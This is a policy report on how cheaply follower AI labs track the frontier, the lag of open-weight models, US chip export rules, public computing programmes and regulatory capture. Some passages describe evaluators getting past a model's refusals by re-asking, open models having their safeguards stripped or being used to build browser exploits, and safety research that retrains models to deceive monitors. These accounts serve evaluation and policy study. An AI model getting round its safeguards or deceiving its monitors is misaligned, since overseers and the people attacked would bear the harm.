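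The figure became famous a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it had made by training V3 further. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion, as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips. The $5.6 million was a notional cost of renting the chips to train V3, since DeepSeek had its own cluster. It left out salaries and data, and DeepSeek's report said that it also excluded earlier research and experiments. Much of the commentary nevertheless took it for the cost of R1, or even of DeepSeek's whole effort. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips in its history.

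DeepSeek gave an honest price for one run, but readers compared it with other companies' total budgets. The run was still remarkably cheap compared with a rival's final run, which is the fair comparison. But R1 may have mattered less commercially than the panic suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

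### What MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed

Better figures for a follower's whole research budget came in January 2026, when MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to publish accounts. Denain and Wu matched the disclosed spending to the models that each company released about a quarter later, and estimated what the final runs had cost:

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
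|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | about $500m |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | about $27m |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | about $32m |

OpenAI therefore spent 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. But following the leading companies is still expensive. The $141 million, which excludes staff, is about 25 times DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million.

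Only MiniMax spent a clearly larger share on final training runs than OpenAI, as would be expected of a company that follows others and saves on experiments. Its result depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. That figure is too low, because the total still includes any research on Hailuo. Z.ai's figure covers only the computing it bought from others, not the hardware it owns.

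Even perfect numbers from three companies could not settle the question, because the companies differ in products, accounting and reporting period as well as in distance from the frontier, and any of these differences might explain the shares. MiniMax and Z.ai are also survivors, since a follower that ran out of money before listing would have published no accounts. Neither has ever led, so their accounts show that $150 million or $200 million a year was enough to follow the leaders in 2025, but not whether it would have been enough without a leader to follow.

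### Why following costs less

Some of the savings come from using other labs' published research. DeepSeek's V3 report described the model's design in detail, so a competitor that adopts a mixture of experts on that evidence does not have to pay to test whether it works at scale.

Knowing that an approach works also helps companies with smaller budgets. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that worked through long chains of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI didn't explain how to build one, but it had shown that the approach worked, so others could focus their experiments on it. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, about four months later.

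A lab with a weaker model can also cut costs through distillation. It collects a large set of prompts, sends them to a stronger model through the ordinary paid interface and stores the answers. It discards the bad ones, for instance by running the code to check that it works, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. This provides worked solutions that would otherwise take expert labour or extensive trial and error in reinforcement learning. The lab must still pay for pre-training.

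How much distillation has helped the Chinese firms is unclear. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than it attributes to DeepSeek or Moonshot. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved MiniMax's models. The evidence of distillation by Z.ai is very weak. Andon Labs, which tests AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu point out that a model could pick that up from the AI-written text now widespread on the web.

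### How far behind they are now

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the most recent measurement of the lag between open-weight and closed models. It measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now leads with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

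The measured lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Lags at release show no steady trend across earlier open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

In June, Dborin (2026) reported in *Prediction* that the lag averaged just under five months across 18 benchmarks and was neither growing nor shrinking. Some individual charts do show the gap closing. When Dborin extended the trend on one popular index, the lag reached zero on 3 December 2026, the day of Raschka's measurement, but he did not believe that projection.

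The lag is longer for hacking, where it matters more. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from summer 2026, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Using a different index in October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 had not narrowed the gap further.

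### What a few months leave to the leaders

A lag of a few months matters most when a danger is new. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability has to decide which tests to run, whom to warn, who may use the model and whether to release it, all while nobody else has that capability. By the time a follower reaches it half a year later, the leader has already made most of these choices. Because the leaders keep stronger models private, they may have had longer to decide than the public dates suggest.

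AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before everyone has the same tools. This is useful, but the leading companies choose which defenders get access. The gap measured so far also may not hold for the next dangerous capability. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

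The leaders' control lasts only until a follower, possibly in Beijing or Hangzhou, publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, and users can remove that model's safeguards. The leaders' caution therefore provides some months of safety. Recent open models already had weak safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

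### Revenue, chips and the rule of November 2026

These companies have much less income to pay for the next model. The accounts MiniMax and Z.ai filed for their listings imply that each took in roughly $64 million over the twelve months in the table above. For every dollar of revenue, MiniMax therefore spent about $2.20 on R&D compute and Z.ai about $3.40, with investors making up the difference. Anthropic spent 91 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025.

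Low prices bring in customers but not much money. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In the same kind of comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Open weights also let other companies sell the same model. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, an American firm that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. A model's developer earns nothing from that traffic unless the licence provides for it.

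Chips may be the tighter limit. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese developers got round this partly by renting chips abroad. For example, a data centre in Malaysia would buy Nvidia chips and sell time on them to a company in Beijing. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in a rule intended to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions (BIS, 2026).

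*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres that start serving such customers later. Those that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

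"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 30% utilisation, those chips would take about ten months to complete a run the size of Kimi K2.5's and seventy years for one the size of Grok 4's. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in under two months. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for experiments without a licence, but hardly enough for a competitive final run. Splitting the run across several sites would not help, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

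The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. Moonshot reportedly expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source attributed the delay partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and expected the chip rule to push the release into 2027.

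Moonshot's forecast is for the worst case. The US government could grant licences, and the rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027. If Moonshot released a model every six months, each two months behind at release, and no other open developer did better, the lag would grow to about eight months just before each new release. With yearly releases, it would grow to about fourteen months.

Z.ai is also trying to reduce the hardware it needs. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that holds up, scarcity will have led to another efficient method that others can copy.

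The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the companies as under pressure from both the American government and their American rivals. Kimi K2.5 and V3 show that a few million dollars' worth of chip-hours can produce a very good model, but the low cost depended partly on American chips and perhaps on answers from American models, and others can cut off both. These firms are now limited less by a shortage of money than by others' refusal to sell to them, partly for national security reasons and partly because competitors are protecting their work.

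### Do open weights disperse power?

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that openness by itself will not make the AI industry more democratic or competitive. They observed that "open" can describe anything from a fully documented system to a bare file of weights. Even the most open system only lets users inspect, reuse and extend it. It does not give them data centres, training data, paid labour or control of the main programming frameworks, two of which came from Google and Meta. The company that releases the model benefits because outsiders improve it and build products around it, and the company can cite its openness when it asks for lighter regulation.

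Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues make much of the opposing case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). A developer that publishes weights no longer has sole control over what the model may do. Others can adapt the model to their own language or values, study it without permission and build on it without fear that the supplier will cut them off. AISI, which takes the dangers seriously, lists similar benefits, such as keeping data private and relying on a model that nobody will change or discontinue. Users can also run capable models on ordinary hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier of a year or less before.

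Events since 2023 only partly support either side. Widder, West and Whittaker had in mind companies like Meta, which used free models to strengthen their dominance. But most of the leading open models now come from Chinese firms with few data centres and modest revenue, and these models have given customers everywhere a cheaper alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon's Ergo fits their account much better, since a free model gives people another reason to rent Amazon's machines. Their complaint about the word "open" also still holds. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, examined sixteen notable releases and found that none provided the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

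Widder, West and Whittaker seem to be right about who can build the next model. Moonshot can give Kimi away to anyone and still have to wait twice as long for its successor because of a US rule. Their critics are right about the use of existing models, which may matter more to a hospital or a small software company. But spreading the ability to build or use models doesn't do much for the people a model harms. If someone uses a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 to break into a clinic, the patients can't get Z.ai to switch it off.

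### Four possible markets

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) uses two questions to classify the markets that might result: how interchangeable will models become, and how much capital will it take to build a competitive one? Gahntz is a senior fellow at Mozilla who wants public policy to spread the gains from AI.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who does well |
|---|---|---|---|
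| Generic AI | yes | low | makers of applications |
| Brent Crude AI | yes | high | owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | no, outside general-purpose work | low | firms with data on a particular field |
| Big AI | no | high | frontier developers |

Kimi K2.5's training run, which cost an estimated $11 million, is the best evidence for the Generic AI scenario, in which models are like medicines whose patents have expired. The fall in prices since 2024 also supports it. But this scenario depends on follower companies keeping their access to chips and to each new discovery, and November's events made that less likely.

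In Brent Crude AI, models are interchangeable, like barrels of oil, but only companies the size of Exxon can afford to build them. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread worry that good open models will turn AI into a commodity. The spending is easier to document. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the hyperscalers would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. It also estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to serve them was growing only three- or fourfold, which favors the companies that own the hardware.

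The case for Specialized Frontiers is weaker. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose software that sends each question to the most suitable of thousands of models, so that a small developer could succeed by being the best at one thing. Several of them work for Martian, which sells such software. The lags of about three months on a general index and six or seven months in hacking show that ability varies by field, but the same few closed developers lead in both.

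The Big AI scenario has the most support at present. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open. Customers still pay more than twice as much for the leaders' models, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter even though cheap alternatives were available. Gahntz argues that only this scenario justifies the frontier developers' valuations, so their investors are betting on it.

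The need for capital looks fairly certain for now, so Brent Crude AI and Big AI are the more likely of the four scenarios. Which of the two happens depends on whether customers keep paying extra for models that are a few months ahead. That may vary with the kind of work, since a firm that summarises invoices has little reason to pay extra, while one that defends a bank against hackers has a very good reason. Gahntz expects the suppliers of chips and computing to win in all four scenarios.

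## Public computing programmes and what they can train

Private companies built every model now within a few months of the frontier. Governments own powerful supercomputers and have long paid for the largest machines in other sciences, but no public institution has trained a model that competes with those of Anthropic, OpenAI or even Moonshot. A shortage of chips explains part of this, though less than one might expect.

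### Four programmes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. It combines government supercomputers with computing time, data and models from more than 25 private partners. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026) names Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. In September 2026 NSF began to make the programme permanent by setting up an operations centre with $35 million over five years. The money pays for a portal, training and user support, while the chips come from the partners and other public budgets. NSF says the programme has supported over 800 research projects so far.

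Academics, non-profits, public agencies and small firms with federal grants may apply if they publish their results, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a guide from a company that sells help with grant applications. Most allocations are small. Nvidia provides a project with at least four servers for a month or more. Four servers with eight H100s each would need about ten years to repeat DeepSeek V3's training run. Voltage Park, a cloud company, gave the whole programme one million H100 hours, which OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have used in 35 minutes. A few selected teams get thousands of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s.

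Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has two machines, which researchers, start-ups and small businesses can use for free. The government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in Isambard-AI at Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn at Cambridge. The government will have invested about £350 million in them by 2030, and has promised another £1 billion to increase AIRR's computing power twentyfold. Computer Weekly reports a five-year timetable for that expansion, whereas OpenAI's capacity grew seventeenfold in two years. In August 2026 the official *AI Research Resource* (2026) page still listed only Isambard-AI and Dawn, though it had added the chipmaker AMD as a partner.

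Switzerland's programme has produced a large language model, Apertus. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released it in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters, and anyone may use it, including commercially. The developers also published the training code and documented the data, which most makers of open-weight models don't do. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 GH200 chips, using up to 4,096 at once. EPFL's *Apertus* puts the investment at over 10 million chip-hours, plus money from the universities' governing board. At $2 per chip-hour, the chip time would cost about $20 million.

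The European Union's plans are much larger. In July 2026 EuroHPC JU, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories" for researchers, public bodies and businesses. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) requires four sites to reach at least 75,000 H100-equivalents and three to reach at least 100,000. Europe's most powerful public AI machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000.

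These computers will be only partly public. Companies will lead the consortia that build and run them, and public authorities will buy computing time in advance. Each computer is estimated to cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU's payments can total up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. If the states only match the EU, public money will total at most about a third of that cost. Hyperscalers may also be customers. A public body will monitor who uses each site, and any major change of ownership will need its approval. No public authority has that power over most private data centres.

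The advertised total for the EU's AI gigafactories is €30 billion, but Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. Member states are expected to match that sum, and further EU funding depends on a budget they have yet to agree. By comparison, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

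### Measured against one company

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. A GH200 contains one GPU of the H100's generation, so it counts as about one H100-equivalent. The table gives each machine's capacity as a share of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and how long the whole machine would need, at 30% utilisation, for a final training run as large as that of each of three private models.

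| Machine | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's capacity | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 0.3% | 6 weeks | 15 months | 10 years |
| Alps | 10,752 | 0.6% | 3 weeks | 8 months | 5 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.4% | 9 days | 3.5 months | 2 years |
| One large gigafactory (planned) | 100,000 | 5.7% | 2 days | 4 weeks | 6 months |

Even if all of Dawn's chips were as fast as an H100, the two British machines together would have less than 0.4% of OpenAI's capacity. All seven gigafactories, each at its minimum size, would have about a third of OpenAI's capacity, but they won't reach that size for years. If OpenAI's capacity only tripled in 2026, in line with its compute budget, one large gigafactory would equal about 2% of the new total.

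The right-hand columns show that JUPITER is large enough to complete a final run of GPT-5's estimated size in one season. But OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing in 2024 as on final runs, and at that ratio JUPITER would first need nearly three years of experiments. No other scientists in Europe could use the machine during that time.

Apertus shows that a public centre can manage the final training run. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that the main run took over 6 million chip-hours and that each chip eventually processed about 723 tokens per second. At six operations per parameter per token, that speed implies about 31% utilisation, close to the figure this report assumes for private developers. Over all the chip-hours, it implies a total of roughly 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly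 more than Moonshot needed for Kimi K2.5 four months later.

Yet Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the CSCS release announcement (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Moonshot had built several large models before Kimi K2.5, while the Swiss team was attempting its first at this scale and also checked whether websites had opted out of AI training. Computation in the final training run does not account for much of the difference between the two models, so experience and choice of data probably do.

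Some of the missing experience was practical, and a company that has trained ten models has already met most of the problems the Alps team faced. Alps also serves other sciences, including weather and climate research, and its engineers had to adapt it to a job that occupied thousands of chips for months. Nodes kept crashing because of a Linux kernel fault that programmers had first reported and patched in 2022 but that remained in the newest version approved for Alps. Other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, so the engineers moved the training data to faster disks. When the team fetched websites' opt-out instructions in bulk, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack.

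### What researchers can do with this capacity

Much useful work doesn't require a frontier training run. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents instead of sending them to a commercial provider, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the base models for an open framework for medical language models.

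Safety research often starts from a finished model. A university group can download an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, remove its safeguards, retrain it to deceive and test whether a monitor detects the deception. That takes tens or hundreds of chips. Independent evaluation needs even less computing, because the evaluator only has to run the model. NAIRR's first projects included work on language model safety and security, according to ExecutiveGov.

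However, outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test a closed model, no matter how many public chips they have. Researchers with a few thousand chips also cannot repeat a leading developer's training run to find out where a dangerous ability came from, or be sure that a safeguard tested on a small model will work on one a hundred times larger. At its present scale, public computing lets outsiders check some of the leading developers' work, mostly after it is done.

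### People, procurement, power and upkeep

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) traced researchers' careers using about 786,000 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020. They found a growing net flow from universities to industry, particularly from elite institutions to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Deep learning specialists and researchers whose work had more impact were more likely to move. The team also matched researchers who left with similar ones who stayed, and found that the leavers' influence, measured by citations, rose at first and then declined the longer they remained in industry.

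These data predate the current boom, and Jurowetzki and colleagues had no figures on salaries, so they couldn't tell how much people left for the pay and how much for the companies' computers and data. Public machines might keep researchers who would leave for computers and data, but not those who would leave for pay. Staff account for a large part of the cost of a frontier model, so a programme that buys only hardware leaves much of that cost uncovered. American policy has favoured hardware over people. While NSF was expanding NAIRR, it cut the number of graduate fellowships it expected to award from nearly 2,600 to 1,500, according to Granted.

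Public procurement is slow even when funding is available. Commersant's *European Commission and the European Investment Bank Group will support the development* reported a plan to open the gigafactory call in early 2026. The call opened at the end of July, with a deadline of 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) then gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027, so that member states could complete their budget procedures. The deadline for the large sites passed on 3 December. Winners will have up to 18 months from signing to start operating at the smaller, first-phase size, so some sites may not open until the second half of 2028. Anthropic, by contrast, rented all 300,000 H100-equivalents of Colossus 1 in a single deal. Governments have good reasons to be slower, such as open competition and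 parliamentary control of spending, but chips lose value during the delay.

Electricity supply limits where these facilities can be built. Isambard-AI is a 5-megawatt facility, which a research campus can accommodate. A gigafactory has to support 120 or 150 megawatts of computing equipment in its second phase, and 150 megawatts would supply about 120,000 American homes. A consortium therefore needs a site with a large grid connection, which private data centre developers also want.

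A public programme also has to pay for its model's successors. Coles and colleagues conclude that the Swiss platform must support continuous work well beyond a single training run. Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026, ten months after the original, and added images, audio and better reasoning to the existing model. According to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*, more than 800 researchers in the wider Swiss AI Initiative share over 20 million chip-hours a year. OpenAI's fleet of chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied that annual allowance in half a day.

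A private developer can pay for its next model with revenue from the last one, or borrow against that revenue. A public laboratory that gives its model away has to ask the finance ministry for more money, competing with hospitals and schools. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in February, will fund one project to train a frontier model. Even if the winner succeeds, it will need money for another model a few months later. This repeated need for public funding is probably the main reason why the few developers at the frontier are private.

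### A research commons

Andy Konwinski's July 2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, calls for governments, philanthropists and willing companies to pool money for a "research commons". Scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing, access to the best models, and technical staff.

Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, but disputes that a few companies should therefore control access to it. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. He also argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, and that letting more people look for errors uncovers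 more of them.

Konwinski concedes that a commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but he hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards methods the companies have overlooked. The Chinese developers give that hope some support. Britain's extra £1 billion comes to about £200 million a year over five years, which is more than MiniMax or Z.ai, which follow the frontier, spent on research computing in a year. A medium-sized country could therefore pay for a model that follows the frontier, provided that it spent nearly all the money on that model and turned away hundreds of other projects. The members of a commons would find that hard to agree on, because a commons exists to serve many projects.

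Openness also makes the dangers Konwinski describes harder to contain, because nobody can recall published weights if a fault is found later. The commons could publish its research but withhold its most capable weights. It would then have to decide who gets access, which is the decision it was meant to take away from Anthropic, though it might at least decide in public.

### An allied project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, assumes that frontier training will become too expensive for almost anyone. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was possible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and it would require about 5 gigawatts and hundreds of billions of dollars. The options would then be projects run by giant companies, projects run by single states, or a joint project. Belfield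 prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, arguing that it would be more legitimate, more secure and less likely to provoke rivals.

The partnership would begin with a pilot project and grow if that went well. It would then absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Training would take place at heavily guarded sites because, according to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had good enough security to reliably keep out organised criminals, let alone a hostile state. An international agency would monitor national regulation, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the partnership weakens if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, make huge concentrations of hardware unnecessary.

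If the plan worked, it could concentrate power more than the market has. Customers, researchers and governments that dislike one developer's decisions can now turn to another. Once the partnership had absorbed its competitors, only one frontier project would remain, under American leadership, and its members would also control who could buy the chips to start a second. Konwinski's warning that "good intentions are not a governance system" applies to officials as well as executives.

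The allied countries in Belfield's plan are supposed to provide a check, but an ally that depends on the project for its chips is in a weak position to object. Public bodies do answer to courts and voters in a way that companies don't, although people in countries outside the partnership would have no vote in it. The plan would be safer if members could leave with their share of the hardware, or if a second project continued and the two could be compared. Either condition would reduce the central control that makes the partnership attractive to people who fear a race.

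## The 2023 licensing proposal and the claim that risk talk helps incumbents

Belfield's allied project would openly concentrate control in the name of safety. Many critics suspect that frontier developers' warnings of catastrophe also concentrate control, though less openly, by producing rules and attitudes that favour the leading companies. This suspicion became widespread in May 2023, when the head of OpenAI asked the US Senate for a licensing agency and, two weeks later, signed a public warning about human extinction.

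### A hearing, a statement and a white paper

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and longtime critic of the AI industry. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records that Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three specific reforms. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, tests for dangerous abilities such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts.

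Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to decide who needs a licence would be to set a threshold of compute. He would have preferred one based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. He said the regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google" and on the few others in the lead. OpenAI repeated the exemption that month in a post on governing superintelligence, where it described licences and audits as "burdensome mechanisms".

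Marcus also wanted an agency, and compared its job to reviewing new drugs before they are sold. But he warned the senators about regulatory capture, particularly rules that do little except shut out small companies that can't afford to comply. Montgomery opposed a new agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

Altman said very little about extinction that day. Senator Richard Blumenthal read a line Altman had written years earlier, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. When Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

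On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

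Three weeks later, Perrigo (2023) revealed in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* what OpenAI had asked the EU for. The EU was drafting its AI Act, which places heavy duties on AI systems it classes as "high risk". Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, though people might use it in high-risk ways. It asked the EU to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.

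The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 omitted the amendment and no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave the makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, an approach OpenAI supported. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate because Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction.

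OpenAI did most of this lobbying before Altman testified to the Senate, but he was still criticising the Act in May 2023, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI wanted strict rules for powerful future systems and light ones for the products it was already selling, which are consistent positions that were both convenient for the company.

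### Stigler's theory and four mechanisms

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He concluded that regulation "is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In his account, industries demand regulation and governments supply it. A government can do things for a company that the company cannot do for itself, such as barring newcomers from its market, and the company can offer politicians money and votes in return.

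The public pays for this but rarely stops it, for a reason Mancur Olson gave in 1965. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to each of three companies and costs 300 million people a dollar each. The companies will hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone will spend an afternoon writing to a senator to save a dollar.

The theory predicts that companies will seek rules that hurt their rivals and resist rules that hurt themselves. OpenAI's efforts in Brussels look like the second kind of lobbying. Critics suspect that the licensing proposal was the first kind, but their broader complaint about risk talk involves at least four mechanisms:

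1. A warning that AI could end the world advertises how powerful the product is, which attracts customers and investors.
2. Licences and audits cost small rivals proportionately more than they cost the leaders.
3. Talk of distant dangers draws attention away from the harms that existing products cause.
4. Officials who fear a technology they don't understand come to depend on the advice of the companies that build it.

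Only the second requires a law, so the failure of the licensing proposal doesn't refute the others.

### Warnings as advertising

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turned the critics' complaints into a formal argument. Most of the group are philosophers, but Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. In their reconstruction, talk of extinction distracts from real harms today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. Swoboda and colleagues tested the argument by asking whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

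Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, before the statement on extinction, and Swoboda and colleagues think its success explains both the investment and the alarm. This seems right for 2023. Later financing also supports this view, since the lenders behind Anthropic's chips asked for rent, collateral and a guarantee from Broadcom, which they could want without believing in superintelligence.

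That leaves the effect of the warnings themselves unmeasured. They may have attracted some investors, scared off others, and helped companies hire. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that some researchers who study AI's present harms complain that talk of existential risk helps the companies responsible for those harms recruit staff. The complaint is plausible, because a young researcher who fears a catastrophe may well want to work where the most powerful models are. But nobody seems to have counted how many people were recruited this way.

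### Licences and rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and a fixed cost is the simplest way to do it. Suppose a licence costs every developer $20 million a year in tests, audits, security and lawyers. This figure is invented and is not an estimate of the cost of Altman's proposal.

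| Annual revenue | Licence cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $47 billion | $20 million | 0.04% |
| $50 million | $20 million | 40% |

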